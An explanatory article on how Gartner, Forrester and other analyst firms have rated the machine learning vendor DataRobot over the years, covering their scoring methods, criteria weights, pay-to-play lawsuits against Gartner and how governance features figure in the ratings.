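# How Gartner, Forrester and other analysts have rated DataRobot, and what their reports count as AI governance tooling

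## How do analyst firms decide where to place a vendor such as DataRobot?

DataRobot sells software that companies use to build, run and monitor machine learning models and AI agents. Jeremy Achin and Tom de Godoy, former colleagues at Travelers Insurance, founded it in 2012 in response to a shortage of data scientists. The company became known for automated machine learning (AutoML), in which software chooses and tunes models with little hand coding. It now sells an "Agent Workforce Platform", which extends the same tools to AI agents working inside business processes. According to *DataRobot*, a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, investors valued the company at $6.3 billion in 2021, and its annual recurring revenue reached $176 million in the year to January 2022.

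Companies find such software hard to judge before they buy it. In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, a study of Gartner's methods, Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh point out that companies make these purchases rarely and at great cost, and learn what a product can do only after installing it. Buyers also have to guess whether the vendor will survive. Research firms such as Gartner and Forrester sell outside opinions on both questions, usually by subscription, and buyers use their comparisons to draw up shortlists.

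### Four kinds of report

Gartner's best-known product is the Magic Quadrant, a chart that plots the vendors in one market by Ability to Execute (vertical axis) and Completeness of Vision (horizontal axis). Vendors that score high on both are Leaders, and those that score low on both are Niche Players. Challengers execute well but have a weaker vision, while Visionaries have a strong vision but have proved less able to deliver it. Gartner reserves the format for established markets, and its *FAQ* on Magic Quadrants advises buyers not to use the chart as their only selection tool.

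A companion report, Critical Capabilities, scores products instead of companies. Analysts choose three to seven use cases and the features that most distinguish the products on the market. They rate each product on each feature from 1 (poor) to 5 (outstanding), as Gartner's *FAQ* on Critical Capabilities explains. A product's score for a use case is the weighted sum of its feature ratings, so the same product can score well in one use case and badly in another.

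Gartner may publish a Market Guide when a market is too young or unsettled for such comparisons, or when it is old and its products have become interchangeable. The guide defines the market and describes some "representative vendors". A vendor may advertise its inclusion, but Gartner does not rate or position vendors in these guides.

The Forrester Wave scores vendors and sorts them into Leaders, Strong Performers, Contenders and Challengers. Challengers are the bottom group in a Wave, whereas a Challenger in Gartner's Magic Quadrant has a high score for execution. The Market Guide is the only one of the four formats that lists vendors without ranking or scoring them.

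### What Gartner weighed in May 2025

*Magic Quadrant for Data Science and Machine Learning Platforms* (Jaffri and Hassanlou, 2025) explains the method behind a chart that Gartner published in May 2025, which places DataRobot among the Leaders. The chart covers data science and machine learning (DSML) platforms, which are software for building, deploying and monitoring models.

Vendors first had to qualify. They had to aim their platform at professional data scientists, machine learning engineers or AI engineers, and the platform had to suit teams that mostly write code. They also needed enough estimated platform revenue, not counting hardware and services, by one of three routes:

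- at least $100 million in 2024;
- at least $50 million in 2024, with growth of at least 20% on 2023;
- at least $25 million in 2024, with growth of at least 40% on 2023.

A vendor with $30 million in revenue could therefore qualify by growing fast, while one with $60 million and 10% growth could not. Each vendor also needed at least ten paying customers in each of two regions, out of North America, South America, Asia/Pacific, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa (counted as one region). It also had to score above 55 on Gartner's Customer Interest Index, which draws on interest from Gartner's own clients, customer reviews and measures of vendor growth.

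These rules excluded some well-known vendors, such as Posit, which missed the interest threshold, and KNIME, which failed the test for code-centric teams. Neither exclusion means the product was judged poor, and Jaffri and Hassanlou caution that a vendor's disappearance from the chart doesn't necessarily mean their opinion of it has changed.

The analysts then assessed the remaining vendors on fifteen criteria, seven for execution and eight for vision, with these weights:

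| Axis | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to Execute | Product or service; overall viability | Market responsiveness and record; marketing execution; customer experience | Sales execution and pricing; operations |
| Completeness of Vision | Market understanding; offering (product) strategy; innovation | Marketing strategy; sales strategy; business model | Vertical or industry strategy; geographic strategy |

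Gartner gives the weights as words such as "High" rather than numbers, so a reader cannot recompute a vendor's position. Six of the fifteen criteria mainly concern sales, marketing or finances. Overall viability, which covers financial growth and the diversity of the customer base, carries the same High weight as the product. Marketing execution covers visibility, brand awareness and community, so a company with a strong product can score lower on it because its brand is little known.

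The Magic Quadrant has no criterion called governance, but Jaffri and Hassanlou describe better AI governance as a must-have in this market, praise Domino Data Lab's governance tools and fault Cloudera's risk controls. Such judgements can affect a vendor's position on the chart only through broader criteria such as product or innovation, where they are combined with everything else the analysts considered. Gartner's companion report, *Critical Capabilities for AI Platforms for Data Science and Machine Learning* (2026), covers DataRobot and 17 other vendors and scores "Governance, Risk, and Project Mgmt." separately from items such as model development and agent building. For a buyer who cares mainly about governance, that score is more informative than a position on the Magic Quadrant.

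### Forrester's method, and what weights do

Forrester's approach is more like Critical Capabilities. In *The Forrester Wave*, Gualtieri, Curran and colleagues (2022) scored 15 vendors of AI and machine learning platforms on 25 criteria for the third quarter of 2022, and placed DataRobot among the Leaders. The chart's vertical axis shows the strength of each vendor's current product, and the horizontal axis shows the strength of its strategy. Market presence (revenue, customers and staff) determines only the size of each vendor's marker.

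The analysts drew on a detailed questionnaire, demonstrations, briefings, and customer surveys or interviews. Each vendor had to supply three customers willing to complete a confidential survey, which is a weakness because vendors are unlikely to nominate unhappy customers. The analysts accepted no material after 26 April 2022, scored the vendors relative to one another and let them check the findings for accuracy before publication. Vendors could receive a placement even if they declined to take part in the full process, as Microsoft did.

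Forrester publishes its scores and weights in a spreadsheet and encourages readers to change the weights. Gartner's clients can do the same with Critical Capabilities. An invented example shows how much can turn on this. Suppose two vendors have the following scores out of 5:

| | Governance | Modelling | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A (invented) | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Vendor B (invented) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

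A bank worried about its regulator might give governance 60% of the weight, and modelling and agents 20% each. Vendor A then scores 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.0, and vendor B scores 3.5. A retailer that mostly wants to build agents might give governance 20% and the other two 40% each, which puts B ahead by 4.0 to 3.5. If modelling and agents always share the remaining weight equally, the vendors tie when governance carries 40%, and A leads at any higher figure. A published ranking therefore depends on the priorities of whoever set the weights, and a buyer with different priorities should expect a different order.

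### Do paying clients do better?

Gartner sells research to buyers and advice to the vendors it rates. Critics have long charged that vendors who pay receive better placements. In a post by its ombudsman, Gartner (2009) acknowledged that most vendors in its Magic Quadrants are usually clients in some way, but denied that client status or spending affects inclusion or position. The firm has repeated the denial since, and *What does it cost to be included in Gartner research?* (DiPerna, 2019) answers "nothing". Gartner describes its evaluative research and its strategic advice to vendors as separate channels, and Gartner (2025) adds that vendors who are clients do not learn of future research early. Forrester addresses the issue more briefly in its 2022 Wave, where Gualtieri and colleagues state that all the firm's research follows its Integrity Policy.

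The Real Story Group's *Of Mystical Quadrants and Analyst Independence* makes a milder charge that is harder to dismiss. It grants that vendors typically cannot buy a rating, but argues that clients gain access to analysts and can lobby for a better one. Real Story Group is a competing analyst firm that advertises its loyalty to buyers, so it has an interest in the argument. But the ombudsman's 2009 post concedes that only clients get feedback from Gartner's analysts, though any vendor may brief them. A vendor can use that feedback to adjust its plans and how it presents them.

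Rich (2013), a former Gartner analyst, similarly argues in *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants* that vendors cannot directly buy ratings, though he allows that money can influence the process. He also writes that analysts' pay does not depend at all on what vendors spend. However, according to the facts recited by the Connecticut Supreme Court in *NetScout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2020), analysts who helped to place vendors also marketed and provided consulting to them, and Gartner judged analysts' performance partly on the revenue they generated, including consulting sales. The two accounts may describe different periods, since Rich had left Gartner more than six years before he wrote, or different readings of the same arrangement, since the court was reading the record in the light most favourable to NetScout.

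Outsiders can hardly test the charge that clients score higher, because Gartner keeps its clients' names confidential. Pollock and Williams studied how analysts make a Magic Quadrant and how people use it, but did not measure whether the charge is true. They found buyers who joked that the tool might be flawed but still relied on it. The closest thing to a statistical test came from the NetScout lawsuit.

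The first of the two main lawsuits came from ZL Technologies, an email archiving company that Gartner had classed as a Niche Player every year since 2005. Kellblog's *Gartner Sued Over Magic Quadrant for Alleged Damages of $132M* (2009) records that ZL wanted Gartner to disclose its conflicts of interest and the component scores behind its ratings. The trial court dismissed the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011). The judges reasoned that a placement is an opinion that nobody can prove true or false. They observed that only one of the fifteen criteria directly concerned the product, and they saw no indication that Gartner had tested any products. Gartner based its views on conversations with customers and on references supplied by vendors. CMSWire's *How Vendors Learn to Play the Gartner Game*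 recounts that ZL later rose to Visionary and, in late 2013, to Leader. The article hints that ZL had learned how to handle Gartner, but it gives no figures for ZL's spending, and a better product would explain the rise just as well.

NetScout, which sells tools for monitoring computer networks, declined to buy Gartner's consulting services before Gartner named it a Challenger in 2014. In its complaint, quoted in Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*, NetScout called Gartner's business model "extortionate by its very nature". On 2 December 2013, a draft showed NetScout as a Leader. The next day, NetScout turned down a paid advisory session. By 4 December it was on the line between Leader and Challenger, and on 5 December, after the lead analyst wrote that he had "tweaked some of the weightings", it was well inside the Challengers' quadrant.

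The Connecticut Supreme Court was not persuaded. Almost every vendor's position had worsened as the analysts revised the chart, NetScout's position relative to the others had stayed roughly constant, and no email tied the changes to spending. NetScout's expert found a correlation between spending and rank, but only after leaving out the two vendors that had spent the most, both of which ranked level with NetScout or below it. This is fair evidence that Gartner did not simply sell places in that report. It is much weaker evidence against the milder charge that spending brings a modest advantage, because a handful of vendors in a single market could not reveal one, and the trial court had restricted NetScout's access to evidence about Gartner's dealings with other companies.

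The court ruled for Gartner because the ratings were opinion and the evidence of pay-to-play was insufficient. It likened claims of objectivity to "puffery", advertising language too vague to prove or disprove. Gartner (2020) announced that the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", which goes well beyond the ruling. Gartner (2024) also presents Magic Quadrants as "rigorous, fact-based analysis", but the legal notice in the 2025 report warns readers not to take its contents as statements of fact.

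### Which reports reach the public

Most Gartner and Forrester research sits behind a subscription. The free copies in circulation are largely reprints, which vendors pay for the right to distribute. The NetScout case put numbers on this trade. Of 40,000 subscribers with access to the 2014 report, a little over 4,000 viewed it. Online reprints bought by vendors drew about 18,700 views, and vendors ordered another 2,000 copies on paper. (One person may account for several views, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

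A vendor has little reason to pay for a licence to share a chart on which it does badly. Carahsoft's page *Magic Quadrant for Data Science and Machine Learning Platforms* offered the 2025 DSML report under the name of Dataiku, one of the report's Leaders. Even a Market Guide, which contains no ratings, can serve as publicity, and *Market Guide Reprint Tips*, a page of marketing advice, suggests that representative vendors use the listing to "enhance credibility". Licences also expire, as a notice on Mitratech's *Prevalent Recognized as a Representative Vendor in 2022 Gartner® Market Guide* shows. The public record of any vendor, including DataRobot, therefore leans towards recent and favourable results, and old or weak placements are the hardest to document.

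## How has Gartner rated DataRobot as a data science platform?

Gartner named DataRobot a Visionary in its Magic Quadrant for data science and machine learning platforms in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and a Leader in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Gartner published no edition in 2022 or 2023.

| Edition | DataRobot's quadrant | Vendors | Leaders | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Visionary | 17 | 4 | 24% |
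| 2020 | Visionary | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| 2021 | Visionary | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 2024 | Leader | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 2025 | Leader | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 2026 | Leader | 18 or 19 | – | – |

The Leader label became less exclusive over these years, going from about one vendor in four in 2019 to one in two in 2025. But even the vendors in the bottom half of the chart had to meet Gartner's entry requirements.

### A Visionary from 2019 to 2021

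DataRobot chose not to take part in the 2018 edition. It explained in a blog post at the time that the chart "paints a too broad brush view to provide clarity" and set complementary tools against one another. The objection had some merit, since the same chart covered tools for expert programmers and tools for business analysts. But in February 2019, after Gartner had placed it as a Visionary, DataRobot added a note to the post saying it had reconsidered. Its refusal may not fully explain its absence in 2018, because Gartner can rate a vendor that doesn't cooperate, as it did with Anaconda in 2024.

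DataRobot (2019) announced in January of that year that Gartner had placed it for the first time, among 17 vendors that had met thresholds for revenue and customer numbers. In its blog post on the placement, the company promoted automation as a way to turn business staff into "citizen data scientists", people who build models without specialist training. This pitch gave DataRobot a reputation that Gartner still counted against it in 2025.

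In the 2020 edition, Alteryx, Databricks, Dataiku and MathWorks became Leaders, while KNIME and RapidMiner lost that status, according to KDnuggets' *Leaders, Changes, and Trends in Gartner 2020 Magic Quadrant*. DataRobot remained a Visionary, one of seven, despite strong growth in revenue, users and brand recognition. It had also bought three companies to fill out its product: Cursor (data collaboration), ParallelM (running models in production) and Paxata (data preparation).

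Solutions Review's *What's Changed* puts DataRobot between Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2021, "just a stone's throw away" from the Leaders. Its strengths that year included automated help for data scientists, a "Humble AI" feature for managing the quality of predictions, and attentive customer service. Since Visionaries by definition score well on vision, DataRobot must have fallen short on Ability to Execute in all three editions. It is less clear which part of execution was the problem. KDnuggets explains why Google and Microsoft missed the Leaders quadrant in 2020, but not why DataRobot did.

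### The gap, and the rise to Leader in 2024

When Gartner returned to this market in June 2024, Jaffri, Popa and colleagues (2024) called the report "a new Magic Quadrant" and therefore listed no vendors as added or dropped. They did not explain the pause. DataRobot also wrote of "the years since Gartner last released" such a report, and described its placement among the Leaders as its first. Abramowitz (2026), in *Dataiku named a Gartner Magic Quadrant Leader for 5th consecutive year*, must be counting editions rather than calendar years, because Dataiku's five placements as a Leader span the gap, running from 2020 to 2026.

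DataRobot rose from Visionary in 2021 to Leader in 2024, but so did Microsoft, Google and AWS. Altair, a Niche Player in 2021, also became a Leader after buying RapidMiner. Of the six Leaders of 2021, only Databricks, Dataiku and SAS kept the label. IBM dropped to Challenger and MathWorks to Niche Player, and TIBCO was no longer on the chart. DataRobot may well have improved, as it argued at the time, pointing to new support for people who write code and to its generative AI features. But the change in rating is a poor measure of how much it improved, because the 2024 report was a new one on a market that generative AI had shaken up.

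Gartner's 2024 profile of DataRobot was mixed. Jaffri, Popa and colleagues praised the ease of building both predictive and generative models, the teams that DataRobot sends to work with customers, and its understanding of how business staff and specialists work together. They warned that leadership changes and high staff turnover might make it harder to keep customers satisfied. DataRobot's prices were among the highest in the report, and its tools for managing, exploring and labelling data were behind those of its peers.

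### The 2025 profile

In the May 2025 edition, DataRobot was one of eight Leaders among sixteen vendors. Virtualization Review's *Databricks Edges Out Cloud Giants in Gartners Agent Focused Data Science ML* (2025) compares that chart with the earlier one and finds that the only change among the Leaders was that IBM joined them and SAS moved down to Visionary. The number of Leaders stayed at eight, but their share rose to half because the chart lost three Niche Players (Anaconda, KNIME and Posit) and gained only Snowflake.

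Jaffri and Hassanlou credit DataRobot with three strengths. They think its change of strategy towards business applications in which several AI agents work together suits companies that want to build such systems. They also like its purchase of Agnostiq, whose open-source platform Covalent spreads computing work over many machines, because it fits that strategy. The third strength is the Unmet AI Needs Survey, which DataRobot ran to understand the problems of people who lead AI work in companies.

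These are all judgements about DataRobot's direction, and none shows that its software does something better than a rival's. The survey counts for especially little as a strength because it is also marketing. *A 3X Leader for the Agentic Era* (DataRobot, 2026) cites the 2026 survey's finding that 94% of organisations had operational failures after deploying AI agents, and presents the company as the remedy.

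The cautions are more concrete:

- **Community.** People see DataRobot as poorly suited to expert data scientists. Gartner expects this view to outlast the rebranding of late 2024 and to make it harder to build a community of practitioners.
- **User experience.** Frequent updates have made it difficult to find one's way around the interface and to move between its low-code and coding tools.
- **Partnerships.** The plan for an ecosystem of business applications depends on other software companies agreeing to provide integration and support.

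The caution about community is awkward for a Leader in this market because Gartner requires platforms on the chart to suit teams that mostly write code. However, the caution is about how people perceive DataRobot, and Jaffri and Hassanlou do not say that the perception is correct. The caution about partnerships qualifies the first strength, because DataRobot does not fully control the strategy that Gartner likes.

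The 2025 profile criticizes the interface, whereas the 2024 profile listed ease of use as a strength. The 2025 wording roughly suggests that the updates that broadened the product also cluttered it, which could explain the change. The earlier warnings about price, staff turnover and data management are gone. That may reflect progress, but Gartner gives every vendor exactly three strengths and three cautions, so a problem can drop off the list because the analysts found something more pressing.

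### Where governance appears, and where it doesn't

Governance is in neither of DataRobot's lists for 2025, although the same report calls better AI governance a must-have. Other vendors' profiles do mention it:

| Vendor | Quadrant in 2025 | Gartner's remark on governance or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Domino Data Lab | Visionary | Strength: governance tools for regulated industries, "ahead of competing vendors" |
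| SAS | Visionary | Strength: distinctive tools for managing several types of model risk |
| Cloudera | Visionary | Caution: workflows and risk controls weaker than those of market leaders |
| DataRobot | Leader | None among its strengths or cautions |

Domino's tools let customers automate collecting and reviewing the evidence that a model complies with a law or an internal policy. SAS appeals to companies that can tolerate little risk, such as those in regulated industries. Gartner thought Cloudera's purchase of Verta, a model management software company, might fix Cloudera's weakness.

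Strong governance was not enough to make a vendor a Leader. Domino stayed a Visionary, and SAS lost its place among the Leaders in the same edition in which Gartner praised its model-risk tools. Virtualization Review suggests that IBM might have risen partly because of its governance software, but Gartner lists IBM's strengths as its flexibility, its data capabilities and the research that goes into its products.

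Gartner's profiles list only three strengths for each vendor, so the omission of governance is weak evidence that Gartner thought DataRobot was poor at it. The 2024 profile did not list governance as a strength either, but DataRobot had the highest governance score in Gartner's companion report that same month. The profile's introduction also noted DataRobot's growing focus on governance and its membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-convened group.

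DataRobot has linked its 2025 placement to governance, although Gartner's published reasons for that year do not include it. The company wrote that it believed the recognition reflected, among other things, "our highly-regarded governance and safety capabilities". In the press release, its chief executive, Debanjan Saha, made a similar link to "enterprise-grade governance" (DataRobot, 2025). Both statements begin with "we believe" and are the vendor's claims about Gartner's reasons.

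Like DataRobot, Dataiku and Databricks, both Leaders in 2026, and Domino, a Visionary, said they believed their placements that year were linked to governance. Vendors in different quadrants all give this explanation, so a buyer learns little from it about any of these products.

These announcements also present the chart's axes as if they were awards. DataRobot announced in the headline of its 2020 press release that Gartner had recognised it "for its ability to execute". But Gartner had classed it as a Visionary that year because it fell short on that axis.

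### The renamed report of 2026

Gartner published the next edition on 22 June 2026 under a new title, *Magic Quadrant for AI Platforms for Data Science and Machine Learning*. In January, Jaffri (2026) had already written in *AI Platforms Accelerate Data Science and Machine Learning Market Velocity* that DSML platforms were "now defined as AI platforms for DSML", and had advised companies to focus on delivering AI models across the whole business. Wiley, Uhlenhuth and colleagues, in *Databricks positioned highest in execution and furthest in vision*, interpret the new name as a sign that companies are moving from building models to running applications made of agents. This is a vendor's interpretation, but it agrees with Gartner's 2025 description of a market that had outgrown classical data science.

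Most of the same vendors still compete, so the new title marks a widening of the old market. Domino Data Lab (2026) treats it as the same report renamed. DataRobot's announcement still uses the old title, which could lead a reader to think that Gartner published two different charts that month. Domino gives the number of vendors as 19, while Carahsoft's *Magic Quadrant for AI Platforms for Data Science and Machine Learning* gives 18, which is more likely because it matches the list in Gartner's companion report.

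Gartner again named DataRobot a Leader. It rated Databricks highest on both execution and vision, as it had in 2025. Siemens, which had bought Altair, reported that Gartner placed it as a Visionary, down from Altair's placement as a Leader in 2025.

DataRobot's press release does not include any Gartner assessment of its product. Saha again offers a "we believe" explanation, this time that customers want agents that work across different clouds and data sources, with governance included. On its page for the report, DataRobot lists flexible deployment, hands-on support and partnerships with Nvidia and Dell as benefits to its customers. These may repeat strengths Gartner listed, but DataRobot presents them as its own description. A buyer would need the full report to find out whether the 2025 cautions still stand.

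### What customers say

DataRobot often cites its placement alongside its score on Gartner Peer Insights, a website where customers review business software. In June 2026 the company reported a score of 4.6 out of 5 from 789 reviews, the same score as in June 2024 (538 reviews) and June 2025 (707 reviews). Gartner runs the site but says the reviews are individual users' opinions and do not represent its own views.

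Gartner Peer Insights' *Product Information on DataRobot Agent Workforce Platform* lists 791 ratings, of which 64% were five stars and 32% were four, so the scores do little to distinguish a good product from a very good one. Ratings for competing products bear little relation to their makers' positions on the Magic Quadrant. Dataiku had 4.7, and Domino, a Visionary, reported the same 4.6 as DataRobot. Amazon's SageMaker and Alteryx both had 4.4, although in 2025 AWS was a Leader and Alteryx a Niche Player. Reviewers score a product their own company uses, whereas the analysts compare vendors and give weight to matters such as finances and strategy.

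However, the two kinds of evidence are not wholly independent. Customer reviews feed into the interest index that helps determine which vendors qualify for the chart, and in 2024 Gartner's analysts cited Peer Insights reviews when they criticised Databricks' performance and SAS's prices.

Vendors also choose which reviews to quote. In its 2026 press release, DataRobot quotes a systems engineer at a bank: "AI agents simplify deployment and automate routine tasks with built-in monitoring." On the review site, the quote is the headline of a four-star review, in which the engineer also says that the bank turned to agents after job cuts and is "still in an early adopter's phase".

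The full reviews are more useful than the average rating. Several customers praise DataRobot's governance and compliance features, which Gartner doesn't include in its lists of strengths. Others support the analysts' cautions. A finance director who likes the product overall keeps switching back to the "classic" interface and calls the annual contract expensive, which matches the complaints about usability in 2025 and price in 2024. Another customer had to upgrade to version 10 before moving from version 8 to version 11.

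## How have Forrester and other firms rated DataRobot?

Forrester named DataRobot a Leader in 2019 and 2022, but not in 2024 or 2026. Gartner, by contrast, moved DataRobot up from Visionary to Leader.

| Year | Market that Forrester evaluated | Vendors | Leaders | DataRobot | Gartner's rating that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Automation-focused machine learning | 9 | 3 | Leader | Visionary |
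| 2022 | AI/ML platforms | 15 | 3 | Leader | No edition |
| 2024 | AI/ML platforms | 14 | 5 | Not a Leader | Leader |
| 2026 | AI platforms | 15 | 5 | Not a Leader | Leader |

### A Leader in 2019 and 2022

The 2019 evaluation was a New Wave, a lighter format that Forrester used for emerging technologies. In *The Forrester New Wave*, Carlsson and Gualtieri (2019) compared nine AutoML vendors on ten criteria, seven about the product and three about strategy. They used a survey, a 90-minute briefing with each vendor and customer references. They rated each vendor as "differentiated", "on par" or in need of improvement on each criterion. DataRobot, H2O.ai and dotData were the Leaders.

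DataRobot (2019) reported that it received the top rating on nine of the ten criteria, more than any other vendor. The exception was probably data handling, since Carlsson and Gualtieri wanted more innovation from DataRobot, especially in data management, and its customers hoped for better data preparation tools. One customer also said some features were hard to find in the interface, six years before Gartner made a similar complaint.

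DataRobot won this rating in a narrow field. Forrester left out the cloud providers' AutoML services, as well as vendors that offered automation alongside other ways of building models. DataRobot had by far the most employees working on AutoML, while one rival, DMway Analytics, had a single customer reference. Size also helped DataRobot directly, because the market approach criterion covered revenue, customer numbers, brand recognition and marketing, and only DataRobot got the top rating on it. Gartner's 2019 chart had a broader scope, so DataRobot could fall short there and still lead Forrester's comparison without either firm being wrong.

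By 2022 DataRobot was competing in the broader market. That March, it reported that Forrester had listed it among eight large, established "multimodal" vendors, a category excluded from the 2019 evaluation. In the full Wave that July, Gualtieri and colleagues named three of fifteen vendors as Leaders: DataRobot, C3 AI (which sells AI applications for particular industries) and Palantir (which builds data analysis software for governments and companies).

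The analysts credited DataRobot with growing quickly from an AutoML specialist into a platform for the whole life of a model, partly by buying other companies. They listed four strengths:

- data preparation, a weak spot three years earlier;
- model evaluation and explanation;
- ModelOps, meaning the deployment and management of models in use;
- application building.

Customers liked how easy the platform was to adopt and praised its model documentation and explainability. Documentation and explainability help a company justify a model to an auditor, but governance also includes deciding who may approve a model and checking that it complies with the rules. Gualtieri and colleagues praised Dataiku on those points and rated it a Strong Performer, one category below DataRobot.

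Forrester's analysts found two gaps in DataRobot's product. It needed more tools for enriching the data that goes into models, and it lacked a plug-in framework through which partners could add features. The second criticism was not specific to DataRobot, since Palantir, AWS, IBM and Microsoft all received a version of it. It also seems at odds with the highest possible score for partner ecosystem that DataRobot (2022) reported, although Forrester counted the ecosystem as strategy and the framework as product. A warning about strategy looks more important in hindsight. DataRobot had just launched an "industry cloud", and the analysts thought it would need to put "solid iron" behind it to keep up with its main competitors.

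### No longer a Leader

Forrester published its next Wave on 28 August 2024. Spotlight's online summary, *The Forrester Wave™: AI/ML Platforms, Q3 2024*, lists C3 AI, Databricks, Google, Palantir and SAS as the Leaders. SAS says there were fourteen vendors. Spotlight does not name the other nine, so DataRobot either received a lower rating or was absent. A lower rating seems more likely, because DataRobot had been a Leader in the previous edition and probably met Forrester's entry criteria, which included ten paying enterprise customers and signs of interest from Forrester's own clients.

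This Wave scored each vendor's current product on eleven criteria, including data governance and model governance, each weighted at about 9%, according to Spotlight. A vendor that beat a rival by a full point on both governance criteria would gain only about 0.18 points on its product score. It would lose that lead if it trailed by a point on each of the two criteria for developing predictive and generative applications. DataRobot had the highest governance score in Gartner's companion report that summer, but under Forrester's weights even an outstanding governance score could not by itself make a vendor a Leader.

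In February 2026 Forrester's *The AI Platforms Landscape, Q1 2026* (2026) surveyed 40 vendors. The Wave that followed in the summer covered 15, including DataRobot (Forrester, 2026). DataRobot was not among the Leaders, which were Google, AWS, C3 AI, Palantir and the workflow software maker Pegasystems (Pega), according to *You are in good company*, a post on Pega's forum (van der Putten, 2026).

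### Did a new definition cost DataRobot its rank?

Forrester says it began covering this market with predictive analytics in 2015, added machine learning to the name in 2017 and moved to "AI/ML platforms" in 2022. It later shortened the name to "AI platforms" because makers of large general-purpose models and platform companies were starting to sell similar things.

The 2026 Wave changed its criteria as well as its name. Forrester (2022) had advised buyers to look first at how much a platform improved data scientists' productivity. In 2026, Forrester explained that AI platforms had for a decade mostly been workbenches where data scientists prepared data and trained models, but that AI agents can also complete work. Its analysts therefore assessed how well each platform models and carries out a company's processes.

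Ten of the fifteen vendors from 2022 were still included in 2026, but Oracle, Pegasystems, Salesforce, ServiceNow and UiPath had replaced Cloudera, H2O.ai, RapidMiner, RStudio and TIBCO. Most of the newcomers built their businesses on workflow, automation or customer management software. Forrester, as quoted by Pega, describes Pega's platform as having "roots in workflow automation".

C3 AI and Pega together name nine of the nineteen criteria, including agent development, application generation, runtime architecture and governance controls. None of the nine covers training or testing models, which had two criteria of their own in 2024, though some of the other ten may. However, Gualtieri (2026), in *AI Platforms For AI Agents*, a Forrester presentation from June, still counts training custom models among the capabilities that an AI platform must have. The presentation also includes governance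 under "scale", alongside performance and security.

DataRobot had already dropped out of the Leaders by August 2024, when Forrester still scored data exploration and model training, and gave predictive applications as much weight as generative ones. Forrester's later changes to its criteria therefore don't explain the drop. Newcomers don't explain it either, since four of the five Leaders in 2026 had also been in the 2022 Wave, and two of those, Google and AWS, had ranked below DataRobot then.

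The new definition explains why Databricks and SAS were Leaders in 2024 but not in 2026 better than it explains DataRobot's rating. It may help explain why DataRobot did not regain its earlier rank after shifting its strategy towards agents.

Another explanation that fits all three Waves is that Forrester may have given complete applications more weight with each edition. Only C3 AI and Palantir were Leaders each time, and in 2022 Gualtieri and colleagues had already described both as focused on complete applications or solutions instead of tools for data scientists. They had warned DataRobot about its industry cloud, which is a similar area. If so, that weakness would have counted against DataRobot more each time.

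This is only a guess, and other explanations fit the public record equally well. The leadership changes and staff turnover that worried Gartner in 2024 may have hurt DataRobot's strategy score. Competitors may simply have improved faster, since Forrester scores vendors relative to one another. DataRobot's scores on individual criteria would help to distinguish between these explanations, but only Forrester's clients and people with a copy of the full report can see them.

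### IDC, ISG and Nucleus Research

Three other research firms have also rated DataRobot, each with its own labels:

| Firm | Market | Year | DataRobot's label | What the label means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | Machine learning operations (MLOps) platforms | 2022 and 2024 | Leader | Top category, based on capabilities and strategy |
| ISG | AI platforms; agentic and generative AI; AI governance and operations | 2026 | Innovative | Above the median on product, but not on customer experience |
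| Nucleus Research | Data science and machine learning platforms | 2024 | Accelerator | Easy to use and quick to put in place |

IDC assessed the narrowest market, MLOps, which covers deploying models, monitoring them and keeping them up to date. DataRobot (2024) reports that IDC assessed ten companies, using surveys and interviews with vendors, public information and the experiences of users. IDC published the assessment in November 2024, less than three months after the Forrester Wave in which DataRobot was not a Leader.

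IDC listed governance among DataRobot's strengths. DataRobot's *IDC MarketScape* extract describes a "comprehensive" approach that covers models and other AI assets from creation to monitoring. This is more specific than anything in Gartner's 2025 profile of DataRobot. However, IDC judged governance as one part of running models, and a company might also need to govern AI it bought elsewhere.

ISG rated DataRobot "Innovative" in all three of its 2026 guides, which covered between 28 and 33 vendors each. In ISG's *AI Platforms Buyers Guide* (2026), the label means that a vendor beat the median on product but not on customer experience. It doesn't measure innovation, despite its name. "Exemplary" vendors beat the median on both scores, "Assurance" vendors only on customer experience, and "Merit" vendors on neither. DataRobot's label is respectable but not a rare distinction, because about half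 of all vendors will always be above the median on product.

DataRobot's weaker result on customer experience does not necessarily conflict with its high ratings on Gartner Peer Insights, because ISG's category covers more than satisfaction. ISG looks at evidence from customers and at how a vendor helps buyers work out costs and returns. It notes that low scorers often lacked public customer evidence or a structured way to measure returns.

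Nucleus Research (2024) rated DataRobot an Accelerator, along with Altair and H2O.ai. Its Leaders, which included Databricks, Dataiku and SAS, combined ease of use with advanced functions. The Accelerator label therefore suggests that Nucleus thought DataRobot's software was easier to adopt than most but less capable than the Leaders' products. Gartner also praised DataRobot's ease of use in 2024 and named it a Leader.

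### Why Gartner and Forrester disagreed in the summer of 2026

*Google named Forrester AI Platforms leader on strategy* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on Forrester's Wave on 11 August, seven weeks after Gartner's chart. DataRobot's product is unlikely to have changed much in between.

Like DataRobot, Databricks and Dataiku were Leaders in Gartner's ratings but not in Forrester's, which covered both. All three vendors come from data science, so the two firms probably disagree more about which abilities matter most than about DataRobot itself.

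Forrester judges data science tools, application building and process automation together. Gartner's June chart covers only data science and machine learning, and Gartner has a separate Magic Quadrant for AI application development platforms, in which Google is a Leader, according to Google Cloud's *Gartner® names Google a Leader in the Magic Quadrant™*. A platform that is excellent for data scientists but average at automating a claims department could therefore lead Gartner's data science chart and finish in the middle of Forrester's.

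Gartner also named a larger share of vendors Leaders, with eight of sixteen in 2025 compared with Forrester's five of fifteen in 2026. Even if both firms had ranked the same vendors in the same order, those in sixth, seventh and eighth place would have been Leaders for Gartner but not for Forrester.

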